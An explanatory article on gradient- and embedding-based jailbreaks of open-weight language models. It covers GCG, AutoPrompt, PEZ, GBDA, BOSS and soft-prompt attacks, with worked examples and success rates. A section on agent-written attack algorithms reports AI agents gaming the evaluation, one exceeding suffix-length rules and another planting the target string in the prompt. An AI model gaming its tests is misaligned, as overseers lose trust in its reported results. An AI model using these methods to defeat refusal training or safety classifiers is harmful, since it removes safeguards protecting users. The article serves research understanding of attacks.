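# Gradient and embedding-space jailbreaks of open-weight language models

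## What does an attacker with a model's parameters have that a chatbot user lacks?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Developers of open-weight models publish these numbers, so anyone can download and run the models. A closed model stays on its provider's machines, and outsiders use it through a chat page or a programming interface. Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and the Chinese company Moonshot claims that its open-weight Kimi K3 beats some leading closed models on certain tasks.

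A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Early jailbreaks were written prompts, such as a story or a role for the model to play. In gradient and embedding-space jailbreaks, the attacker instead computes how each part of the input affects the answer and changes the input accordingly, much as researchers had already done to fool image classifiers. This calculation requires the model's parameters, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight.

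### From a sentence to a probability

Before a model processes the unfinished sentence "The kettle is on the", software cuts it into tokens, units of text from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. A token is often only part of a word, so "kettle" might become "ket" and "tle". Each token has a number in the vocabulary, which the model uses to look up the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. An embedding often contains several thousand numbers. The lookup table is part of the model's parameters.

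The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, so that "kettle" and "on" can bear on what follows the last "the", and then transforms the result using its own parameters. The vectors between the layers are the model's activations. After the last layer the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

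p(token) = exp(score of that token) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Suppose the vocabulary held only "hob", "table" and "moon", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Refusals are also produced one token at a time, which is why the first few tokens of an answer matter so much to attackers.

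Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a chat provider places the user's words inside a longer text, which also contains a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and labels for whose turn it is. The user controls only their own words within it.

### Loss and gradient

Loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the output the optimiser wants. For language models the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability of the wanted text. In the toy vocabulary, "hob" has a loss of 0.41 and "moon" a loss of 2.41. For a longer target, Zou and colleagues multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, and take the negative logarithm of the product:

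loss = −log [ p(first target token) × p(second) × … × p(last) ]

If "hob" has probability 0.67 and is followed by a full stop with probability 0.5, the pair has probability 0.33 and a loss of about 1.1.

The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when the input or the parameters change slightly. The same calculation applies to both, as a model with one parameter shows. Suppose the output is w × x, where w is the parameter and x is the input, and the loss is the squared difference between the output and a target of 6. With w = 2 and x = 1, the output is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16.

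- Training holds x fixed. The gradient with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 1 = −8, so raising w lowers the loss. A step of 0.1 times the gradient takes w to 2.8, and the loss falls to 10.24.
- An attacker holds w fixed. The gradient with respect to x is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. A step of the same kind takes x to 2.6, and the loss falls to 0.64.

In the second case, the attacker has found an input that makes the unchanged model produce nearly the desired output.

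Real networks work the same way with more numbers. Back-propagation, the standard algorithm, works backwards from the loss through the layers and can compute the gradient for every parameter and every number in the input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early, harmless use of input gradients on images. The method starts from a blank picture, keeps the trained weights of an image classifier fixed, and adjusts the pixels until the classifier gives a chosen class a high score. The resulting picture shows what the classifier responds to. An attacker on a language model instead adjusts the input to lower the loss on the answer they want.

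Gradients are harder to use on text than on images because an attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly but can only replace a token with a different token. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and then tests them. Embedding attacks avoid this difficulty by changing the input vectors directly, whether or not the result matches any token.

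The gradient still saves the attacker a great deal of guessing. With ten adjustable tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 500,000 ways to change just one token, and someone who sees only the model's replies has to try them more or less blindly, one query each. The gradient gives a rough estimate of the effect of all 500,000 changes for about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model. The estimate for any single token is often wrong, because the gradient describes small changes and a token swap is a large one, but the attacker can use the estimates to choose which swaps to try first. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about auditors, noting that many attacks that work without the parameters use large numbers of queries to estimate gradients that anyone with the parameters could compute exactly.

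### Refusal training and the safeguards around a model

A model first learns to predict the next token on a huge quantity of internet text. At this stage it has no particular tendency to refuse. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, developers usually then fine-tune the model (train it further) on a much smaller set of good answers. They then collect human comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward in a further round of training. Refusal training is the part of this work that makes a model decline requests its developer disallows, by raising the probability of a refusal after certain kinds of input.

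Safety training doesn't necessarily remove what the model learned earlier. Casper and colleagues note that abilities developers had tried to train away can resurface through jailbreaks or after fine-tuning on a small number of examples. An attacker therefore only has to shift the probabilities at the start of the answer and let the model generate the rest, which is a narrower task than teaching it something new.

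Providers of closed models supplement refusal training with other defenses. Classifiers, usually smaller or specially prompted models, can check the user's message before the main model receives it and the answer before the user sees it, and can stop the exchange at either point. NIST also lists logging, identity checks, bans on abusive accounts, query limits, and withholding token probabilities. It warns that attackers can target the classifiers too, and that a classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. Still, query limits and bans constrain trial-and-error search, because each failed attempt uses up a query and may draw attention.

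Classifiers and bans don't come with a downloaded model, so an attacker who runs it on private hardware faces neither. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own classifiers, but the attacker need not use that company. Refusal training changes the parameters, so the tendency to refuse stays in the downloaded model. The attacker must edit it out or overcome it, and gradient and embedding attacks are ways of overcoming it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". That is right about classifiers and bans when the attacker uses private hardware, but too strong for refusal training.

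### Levels of access

Security researchers classify access to a model as black-box (queries and answers), grey-box (some internal information) or white-box (parameters, internal activations and gradients). A slightly different division is more useful for jailbreaks, because control over the first words of the answer matters a good deal and the usual scheme has no separate category for it.

| Access | What an attacker can observe | What an attacker can change |
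|---|---|---|
| Text only | The finished answer | The wording of the user's messages |
| Text with token probabilities | The answer, and how likely the model found the tokens in it, often with a few alternatives | The wording of the user's messages, and on some services the sampling settings |
| Control over the start of the answer | How the model continues from a chosen opening; probabilities only if the service returns them | The user's messages and the first tokens of the model's answer |
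| Full parameters | Every logit, activation and gradient | The whole input, including the system prompt; the embeddings and activations; the parameters themselves |

If a developer has trained a model to refuse to write limericks, a user who sees only text gets the same refusal whether an attempt was hopeless or nearly worked. A user who also sees token probabilities can distinguish the two. For example, a new wording might raise the chance that the answer opens with "There once" from one in a million to one in a thousand. The user would still see a refusal, but would know which wording to build on. Probabilities can also reveal details of the model's internals. NIST cites work by Carlini and colleagues that used specially designed queries to recover the width of the internal vectors, and one layer of parameters, from closed commercial models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models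 For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of leak among the security risks of grey-box access.

Prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer for it, requires no search. The attacker enters "There once was a baker from Leeds" as the start of the answer, and the model continues from there, where a refusal would be an odd continuation. Some services may allow this and others may not, but no provider can prevent it on a downloaded model, because whoever runs the model assembles the entire sequence of tokens.

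An attacker with a model's full parameters can compute gradients and use them to guide the search for a jailbreak. The attacker can also bypass text by feeding embeddings directly to the model, fine-tune the model to stop refusing, or apply abliteration, which edits the parameters to suppress refusals. It is unclear how much a jailbreak adds for someone who already has these options, and the answer affects how much risk releasing the parameters adds.

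An outsider can have more than chat access to a model without having its parameters. Some providers sell fine-tuning of closed models through an interface, which NIST treats as a form of control over the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement, so far mainly a proposal for auditors, that would let an outsider run gradient calculations on a provider's machines without being able to copy the parameters. Such an outsider could search for jailbreaks as efficiently as someone who had downloaded the model, but the provider could log the work and stop it. The provider cannot revoke a download, and whoever has it can run as many attempts as their hardware allows.

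### Template jailbreaks

An attacker who can only send text will naturally try to write a better prompt. A template jailbreak is a hand-written, reusable framing, such as a role-play, into which the attacker inserts a request. People shared templates widely after the release of ChatGPT, and most later work starts from the explanation of them in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The attacker in that paper has a chat window and cannot see the parameters, alter the system prompt or rewrite earlier messages.

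Wei and colleagues propose two causes, the first of which is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One family of templates instructs the model to open its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and refusals rarely follow such openings in the text it learned from. Unlike with prefilling, the model can still decline to produce the opening. Another family forbids the words models usually use to refuse. Role-plays also exploit competing objectives, by giving the model many instructions about a character.

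The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model may understand requests in a form that its refusal training never covered. The standard example is a request in Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model can learn Base64 from internet text, but its refusal training probably included little or none.

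To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including controls, on 32 harmful requests and labelled the answers by hand. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all from 2023 and long since superseded.

On GPT-4, the agreeable opening worked for seven requests (22%), and a bare greeting in its place worked for two (6%). Neither version worked on Claude v1.3. The contrast was clearer for the ban on refusal vocabulary, which worked for 25% of requests on GPT-4 and 16% on Claude v1.3, but for none on either model when the researchers reversed the rules. The wording of the templates evidently mattered, though the numbers are small and cannot show which training objective was responsible.

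The evidence for mismatched generalisation is clearer. The main Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of the requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude v1.3, but on only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers were mostly too confused to classify. The attack can get round a model's refusals only if the model can read the encoding. Wei and colleagues infer that larger models may have new weaknesses. They also doubt that scale will resolve the conflict between objectives, because the method used to train GPT-4's predecessors explicitly penalises a model for drifting too far from its pretrained behaviour, even during safety training.

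Combining tricks worked far better than using one alone. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3, and for each of the 32 requests at least one method worked on each model. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not score whether it was correct or useful, which matters for any estimate of harm. The results also show that a developer blocked a whole family of templates. The role-play that worked best on GPT-4 succeeded on 75% of requests there but on none with Claude v1.3, which rejected even a harmless request in that framing.

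NIST still used the two causes as its headings for manual jailbreaks in 2025, and judged that leading models remained vulnerable to many of the attacks. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than its popularity suggests. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' internals and claimed only "indirect confirmation". *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the explanation a "prominent hypothesis" about failures that researchers do not understand well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims empirical support for mismatched generalisation from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist individually. However, a successful compound attack is ambiguous evidence because it can exploit both weaknesses at once.

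Wei and colleagues left open whether white-box access would yield more potent jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues took up the question the same year and based their objective on the jailbreak templates, which ask the model in plain words to begin by agreeing. An attacker with the parameters can use that opening as the target text, compute its loss, and search for inputs that make it likely, including strings of tokens that no person would think to write.

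## How can gradients find a text prompt that overcomes refusal?

As the previous section noted, an attacker can replace a token but can't change it slightly. One workaround is to adjust the embeddings until the loss is low, then replace each adjusted vector with the nearest real token. This often fails because the nearest token can be far enough away that the loss is high again. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) calls this problem the "projection gap".

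Some methods keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient to estimate which replacement would help most. Others optimise continuous numbers and convert them to tokens along the way. GCG, which made text attacks work well on the chat models of 2023, uses the first approach, though the idea behind it predates those models.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. Their method represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the current character is 1 and the rest are 0. Replacing one character with another lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. Back-propagation gives the gradient for every entry, including the zeros, so the estimate is a subtraction:

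estimated change in loss = gradient for the new character − gradient for the old character

The same estimate works for tokens, because a token's one-hot vector selects a row of the embedding table. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the current token's embedding is (1, 0), and the gradient of the loss there is (0.5, −1). Switching to a token at (0, 1) changes the embedding by (−1, 1), so the estimated change in loss is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. Switching to a token at (2, 1) changes it by (1, 1), so the estimate is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. An attacker who wants a low loss would try the token at (0, 1) first.

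Scoring every replacement this way takes one forward pass (running the model) and one backward pass (back-propagation). HotFlip uses the scores in a beam search, which keeps several partly altered versions of the text and alters each one further.

Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for changes that raised the classifier's loss on the correct topic, so that it would choose a wrong one. They fooled it on more than 90% of the stories they tried, even counting only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. When they accepted mistakes at 50% confidence, the attack changed about 4% of the characters on average. In one case, a single wrong letter in the word "mood" made the classifier label a world news story as science and technology.

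They found it harder to replace whole words. On a classifier of film reviews, they found only 41 successful examples, 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. Much of the difficulty came from their own rules, which required the new word to resemble the old one in meaning and to be the same part of speech. A jailbreaker can drop those rules. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that an optimiser chooses and the attacker adds after a request, and it can be nonsense as long as it has the right effect. But the jailbreaker wants a chat model to write a particular kind of answer, which is a much more specific result than getting a classifier to pick one wrong label out of four.

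*AutoPrompt* (2020) brought gradient-guided swaps to language models. It searched for prompts that revealed what two early models, BERT and RoBERTa, had learned about facts, sentiment and the relations between sentences. The method picks a position in the prompt, uses the gradient to shortlist tokens for it, measures how likely each token makes the correct answers, and keeps the best one.

### Optimising numbers on the way to text

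PEZ, from Wen, Goldblum and colleagues' *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), keeps a continuous vector for each position of the prompt. It finds the nearest real token to each vector, computes the gradient at those tokens rather than at the vectors, and uses it to update the vectors (*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, 2024). Researchers have used PEZ to recover prompts for image generators as well as for text tasks.

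In a simplified case where each embedding is a single number, one token is at 0, another is at 1, and PEZ's continuous vector is at 0.4. The nearest token is the one at 0, so PEZ computes the gradient there. If the loss at 0 falls as the value increases and each step is 0.05, the vector moves to 0.45, then 0.5, then 0.55. The nearest token is now the one at 1, so PEZ swaps tokens. However, all three steps used the gradient at 0, which doesn't guarantee that the loss is lower at 1, and PEZ doesn't compare the two tokens before it moves.

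*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduced GBDA, which optimises the probabilities of tokens at each position. A position might begin with a 50% chance of "tea" and a 50% chance of "coffee", and the optimiser can shift these to 51% and 49%, but it couldn't make such a small change to the words themselves. To let gradients through, GBDA uses the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces a random choice of token with a weighted blend of tokens. The attacker then samples texts from the final probabilities. GBDA can also penalise text that reads unnaturally, and it tends to produce more nonsensical combinations without that penalty. The weakness is again in the conversion to text, because a model may respond differently to a blend of "tea" and "coffee" than to either word.

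### Weak attacks or robust models?

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested whether refusal training had made chat models resistant to this sort of search. They used GBDA and ARCA, a token-swapping method they considered stronger than HotFlip and its relatives. The attacker could choose up to 30 tokens in an otherwise harmless conversation and had to make the model produce a short toxic phrase. The chat format made this harder than in earlier experiments, because the software always inserts a marker for the model's turn between the attacker's text and the answer.

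When the attacker's tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model without safety training, and 61% on LLaMA. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to chat and to avoid toxic output, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%. The low rates on Vicuna could mean that it was robust or that the attacks were bad at finding prompts that would have worked.

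Carlini and colleagues separated the two explanations with puzzles that had known solutions. GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" it is likely to close the bracket instead. The researchers used brute force to place huge numbers of short token sequences before snippets of Wikipedia, and recorded outputs that appeared about once in a million tries. They then tested whether each attack could produce one of those rare outputs, which brute force had already shown to be possible.

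ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Brute force takes so much computation that the test was limited to GPT-2, but if an attack misses most known solutions on an easy model, its failure on a harder model doesn't show that the harder model is safe. Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images, some of them built on Vicuna, by adjusting the pixels, and succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better text attack might defeat refusal training too.

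### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, published a better attack, GCG, the same year. It combines an objective suited to jailbreaks with a search that uses the gradient to pick candidate changes to the prompt and then checks them.

The loss is the negative log probability of an affirmative opening. If a model refuses to write limericks, the target opening might be "Sure, here is a limerick about kettles". The target repeats the request because, if it were only "Sure", the optimiser could lower the loss with a suffix that told the model to forget the limerick and tell a joke, and the model would agree to tell the joke. The attack doesn't specify the rest of the answer. It relies on the model's tendency to continue as it began, which a later section explains.

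GCG starts with an arbitrary suffix and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the loss and its gradient for every possible token at every position in the suffix.
2. Shortlist the tokens at each position that the gradient predicts will lower the loss most.
3. Draw a random sample of single-token replacements from all the shortlists.
4. Run the model on each resulting suffix and compute the exact loss.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest exact loss and start again from it.

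Suppose the current loss on the limerick opening is 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 14%. The gradient predicts that token A would lower the loss by 0.9, to 1.1, and token B by 0.6, to 1.4, so A looks better. But when the attacker runs the model with each token in place, the exact losses are 2.3 for A and 1.5 for B. GCG therefore keeps B, which raises the probability of the opening to 22%, whereas A would have reduced it to 10%.

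"Greedy" refers to taking the best immediate replacement, and "coordinate" to changing one position at a time. AutoPrompt also checks its candidates, but it chooses a position first and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests replacements across the whole suffix. Zou and colleagues call this a "seemingly minor change" but find that it makes a large difference even when both methods test the same number of candidates per step. This is plausibly because some positions have no good replacement at a given step, and AutoPrompt wastes the step if it chooses one of them.

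The same procedure can produce a universal attack, one optimised input that works across many requests. The attacker adds up the losses for several requests and looks for a suffix that lowers the total. The attacker also adds the gradients, after scaling each to the same length so that no request dominates. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the suffix worked on all the current ones. The attacker can add the losses of several models in the same way, and some of the suffixes Zou and colleagues made like this also worked on closed models.

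### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with older methods on two tasks: making the model output an exact harmful string, averaging 16 tokens, and making it attempt to comply with a harmful request. Deciding whether the model had attempted to comply could involve human judgement. They ran a separate attack for each of 100 strings and 100 requests. They then optimised one universal suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which they judged that the attack had worked.

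| Task and model | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string, Vicuna-7B | 88% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact string, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate suffix per request, Vicuna-7B | 99% | 95% | 11% | 4% |
| Separate suffix per request, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Universal suffix, held-out requests, Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% | 3% | 6% |
| Universal suffix, held-out requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84% | 35% | 1% | 0% |

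GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt is clearest when the attack must make the model output an exact string. AutoPrompt was nearly as good at making Vicuna comply with individual requests, and its universal suffix did equally well. Both methods used the new objective and the multi-request procedure in that comparison, so the improvement over the attacks that Carlini and colleagues tested can't all be due to the search. The task was also easier in one respect, because a jailbreaker's request already asks for the forbidden content, whereas Carlini's attacker had to extract a toxic phrase from a harmless conversation.

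Llama 2 was harder to jailbreak, and the better search helped there. Oddly, GCG's universal suffix worked on 84% of new requests, while suffixes made for one request at a time worked on only 56%. This may be because a suffix optimised for a single request can lower the loss by exploiting a quirk of that request's wording, which isn't possible when the same suffix has to work for 25 requests.

Both models date from 2023, and later experiments with GCG have had mixed results. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge the answers. GCG succeeded on 62.6% of requests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% with Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% with GPT-OSS-20B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. On requests for harmful code, the rate for GPT-OSS-20B rose to 12.3%. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack.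 But the three models also come from different developers, and the researchers kept the search small to save computation. Given the earlier results with ARCA and GBDA, a low success rate from a small search is weak evidence of robustness.

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) compared models from two generations that were closer in size. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, GCG succeeded on 49.4% of requests with Qwen2.5-3B, released in 2024, and 5.0% with Qwen3-4B, released in 2025. On a second benchmark, it failed on every request with Qwen3-4B. Plain GCG is evidently much less effective against some newer models, which makes the later improvements more important.

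Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. For GCG on Llama-2-7B, Ciosek and colleagues measured a 17.2% success rate on HarmBench, while *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 43.7% using test prompts that also told the model in plain words how to begin. Rates also depend on the judge. Tan and colleagues measured 93.3% on Qwen2.5-0.5B when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 62.6% when GPT-4o decided whether the same model's answers were harmful. Comparisons within a paper are more reliable because the requests, judge and search budget are usually the same for each method.

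### Better objectives and wider searches

An affirmative opening is only a proxy for compliance, which is what the attacker wants. A model that answers the limerick request with "There once was a baker from Leeds" has complied, yet its loss on "Sure, here is a limerick" may be high, so the optimiser keeps changing a prompt that already works. Several later methods address this. In the summary by Xiao and colleagues, I-GCG, from Jia and colleagues, varies the target opening, changes several positions at once, and starts from suffixes that worked on easier requests. DSN adds a term that makes refusals less likely. GJO removes constraints on the response's pattern and on the end of the target. Other researchers have changed where the adversarial tokens go, or trained a model on successful suffixes to generate new ones.

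Xiao and colleagues identify another problem with universal attacks. GCG minimises the average loss over the training requests, which can hide a failure on some of them. Suppose suffix A has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7 on four requests, and suffix B has 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The averages are 1.0 and 1.05, so GCG would choose A, even though A has made almost no progress on the last request. The average over the harder half is 1.9 for A and 1.15 for B. The new method, BOSS, uses this second average as well as the ordinary loss and the number of requests with an acceptably low loss.

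BOSS also makes several short runs, whereas GCG follows one suffix for hundreds of steps and discards other candidates that might have led to a better one. BOSS uses the combined measures to pick the most promising results, continues from those, and chooses the final suffix from everything it has produced. Each step is still a GCG step, so other GCG variants can use the same scheme.

On Llama 2, BOSS raised GCG's success rate from 43.7% to 78.7%, I-GCG's from 29.8% to 66.8% and GJO's from 64.3% to 82.7%. Using the new measures only to choose the final suffix raised GCG's rate to 65.2%, so selection accounts for much of the gain. BOSS also cut GCG's search time from 471 to 195 minutes. Xiao and colleagues attribute the speedup to the staged search, but both procedures made the same total number of updates, so it isn't clear why BOSS took less than half as long.

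The evidence for a wider search is good on Llama 2, but it doesn't show how much BOSS would help on the newer models where GCG struggles. The researchers optimised suffixes only on Llama 2 and Yi-1.5-9B, both old by 2026. According to a note under the Yi results, the standard deviations are placeholders. I-GCG, a proposed improvement on GCG, also did worse than GCG in this comparison, which suggests that some baselines weren't performing as well as they could.

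Tan and colleagues tried to keep the search from getting stuck by adding randomness. Their variant usually follows the gradient and picks the suffix with the lowest loss, but sometimes accepts a slightly worse one, as in simulated annealing, a standard search technique. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% by the refusal-phrase check, but GPT-4o's judgements showed no clear improvement. The optimiser had probably got better at making the model produce the target opening without getting more harmful answers.

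### Cheaper gradients

Each GCG step needs a backward pass to compute the gradient and many forward passes for the exact checks. Ciosek and colleagues avoid the backward pass during the attack by approximating the gradient. They first collect examples of the model's internal activations and the true gradients, and fit a linear formula that predicts the gradients from the activations. Then, at each step of the attack, they run a partial forward pass to get the activations and apply the formula to them.

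An approximate gradient does little harm in GCG because it only affects which tokens are shortlisted, and GCG still uses the exact loss to choose the replacement. The modified GCG processed about 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second with similar success rates: 50.9% against 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4% against 17.2% on Llama 2, and 4.4% against 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. The 532% increase in throughput that the paper highlights is for a fast attack on embeddings, which has a lower success rate.

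How much computation a faster gradient saves depends on the rest of the search. Zou and colleagues tested hundreds of candidates at each step and found that those forward passes took by far the most computation, so a faster gradient would save little. An attacker also still needs white-box access, because fitting the formula requires true gradients from the same model. The formula may need to be fitted again if the model or the type of request changes.

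If a rough prediction works as well as the real gradient, it is unclear how much the gradient contributes. Ciosek and colleagues tried random suffixes, which worked on 5.9% of HarmBench requests with Qwen2.5-3B, so not just any gibberish works. But they didn't search for better suffixes, so the result doesn't show how well GCG would do if it proposed tokens at random and kept the exact check. That would be a fairer test of the gradient's contribution.

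### Attack algorithms from AI agents

By 2026 there were more than 30 published methods of this kind, with many parts to combine and settings to adjust. *Claudini* (2026) describes an attempt to have this work done by AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run it and act on the results. The main agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and scores of 33 existing attacks and a program for testing new ones. It then repeatedly read the results, proposed an optimiser, implemented it and tested it. The agent wrote the algorithms that search for adversarial prompts, not the prompts themselves.

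One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the safeguard labelled a harmful message as safe, though an attacker would still need to get an answer from whatever model the safeguard was protecting. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful query, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method, which is also called I-GCG but is not the one Xiao and colleagues tested, succeeded on 47.5% of these. The best methods from two independent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

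In a second experiment, the agent had to make three older models output random strings of tokens, a task unrelated to harmful requests. The researchers then used the resulting algorithms for prompt injection, in which text planted in a document or web page takes over a model that reads it. Their target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, had been specially trained to resist such attacks. The best agent-written methods made it print a chosen harmless word in all 50 tests, while the best existing method, after automatic tuning, succeeded 82% of the time. The algorithms therefore worked on a different model and task, though they still needed the new model's gradients to produce each attack.

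The agents mostly recombined known ideas. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, the lowest loss it reached on the random strings was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. Claude's most original contributions were ways to get a stalled search moving again, such as changing a few tokens at random. The best algorithm for random strings was based on ADC, a 2024 method that optimises continuous numbers and gradually forces them towards single tokens. ADC is therefore related to GBDA, which had scored zero on exact strings in 2023. The poor results of PEZ and GBDA evidently reflected those particular methods more than continuous optimisation in general.

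Some of the apparent progress came from gaming the test. Late in one run on the safeguard, Claude began to use longer suffixes than the rules allowed and to search for random starting points that happened to score well. This improved its score on the development query but didn't help on new ones. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5 as an agent. It noticed that it could place the random target string in the starting prompt and get the model to repeat it, a solution the researchers excluded. Testing on 40 queries that the agent never saw guards against much of this, although that is a small sample.

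The comparison on the safeguard model also favours the agents somewhat, because they adjusted their methods for that model over 100 rounds, while the existing methods appear to have run without similar tuning. In the prompt-injection experiment, where the researchers did tune the older methods, the gap was smaller, at 18 percentage points. *Claudini* warns that tuning alone can improve existing attacks considerably, and says that its results are not a step change in jailbreak strength. But the low success rates for off-the-shelf GCG on recent models come from attacks without such tuning, and an attacker with the model's parameters can now have an agent do it.

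## What changes when the attacker optimises embeddings instead of text?

Most of GCG's computation goes to checking which real tokens to put in the prompt. An embedding attack avoids those checks because anyone running a downloaded model can skip the embedding table and feed in any vectors they like.

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into an attack on open-weight chat models and compared it with text attacks and fine-tuning.

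### Free vectors beside a fixed request

The attack keeps the model's parameters and the request's embeddings fixed. After the request, the attacker adds one or more free vectors, each with the same number of dimensions as an ordinary embedding. The target is an affirmative opening, as in GCG. Each optimisation step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every number in the free vectors, then adjusts all the numbers together.

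Schwinn and colleagues tried several update rules and found signed gradient descent the most stable. It changes every number in the vectors by the same small amount and uses the gradient only to decide whether to raise or lower each one. They set no limit on how far the vectors could move. Attacks on image classifiers usually have such a limit so that people don't notice the change to the picture, but this attack doesn't need to hide changes to the vectors from human viewers.

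Like GCG, the attack can target one request or many. If v stands for all the free vectors together, then:

individual attack: find the v that minimises loss(request, v)

universal attack: find the v that minimises [loss(request 1, v) + … + loss(request N, v)] ÷ N

An individual attack optimises new vectors for each request, while a universal attack reuses the same vectors across requests. Neither requires examples of harmful answers, only requests paired with openings of replies that agree to them.

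### Why the search is easier

Suppose one free vector has two numbers, a and b, and the loss is (a − 0.6)² + (b − 0.7)². The vocabulary has three tokens.

| Input | Loss |
|---|---|
| Token at (0, 0) | 0.85 |
| Token at (1, 0) | 0.65 |
| Token at (0, 1) | 0.45 |
| Free vector at (0.6, 0.7) | 0 |

The lowest loss an attacker can reach with a token is 0.45. A free vector that starts at (0, 0) and moves each number by 0.1 per step reaches a loss of 0.41 after two steps, already below the best token's. After six steps it is at (0.6, 0.6) with a loss of 0.01, and the seventh step changes only b and brings the loss to 0. If these were losses on a target opening, a loss of 0.45 would correspond to a probability of 64% and a loss of 0 to 100%.

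The attacker has the same advantage against real models, on a larger scale. Every token's embedding is a vector that the attacker could choose, so the lowest loss with free vectors can't be higher than the lowest loss with the same number of tokens. The gradient is also more reliable than in GCG, because each step changes the vectors only slightly. Each step can also change every position, whereas GCG keeps only one token replacement per step.

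The advantage also applies to universal attacks. Suppose a second request has the loss (a − 0.8)² + (b − 0.3)². No vector brings both losses to zero, but (0.7, 0.5) gives a loss of 0.05 on each request. The best single token for the two requests is (1, 0), with an average loss of 0.39.

### Why the result won't convert to text

Rounding a free vector to the nearest token often fails because it can raise the loss. In the example, the token nearest to (0.6, 0.7) is (0, 1), so rounding raises the loss from 0 to 0.45.

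In that example, rounding at least picks the best token, but only because the loss rises equally fast in every direction. If the a term had four times the weight, the loss would be 4(a − 0.6)² + (b − 0.7)². The free vector would still reach 0 at the same point, and the nearest token would still be (0, 1), but that token's loss would be 1.53, higher than the 1.13 for the token at (1, 0). Distance between embeddings is a poor guide to how the model will respond. The problem gets worse with several free vectors, because the optimiser set them to work together and rounding moves them all. Schwinn and colleagues tried rounding and found, as Zou and colleagues had, that it didn't produce effective text attacks.

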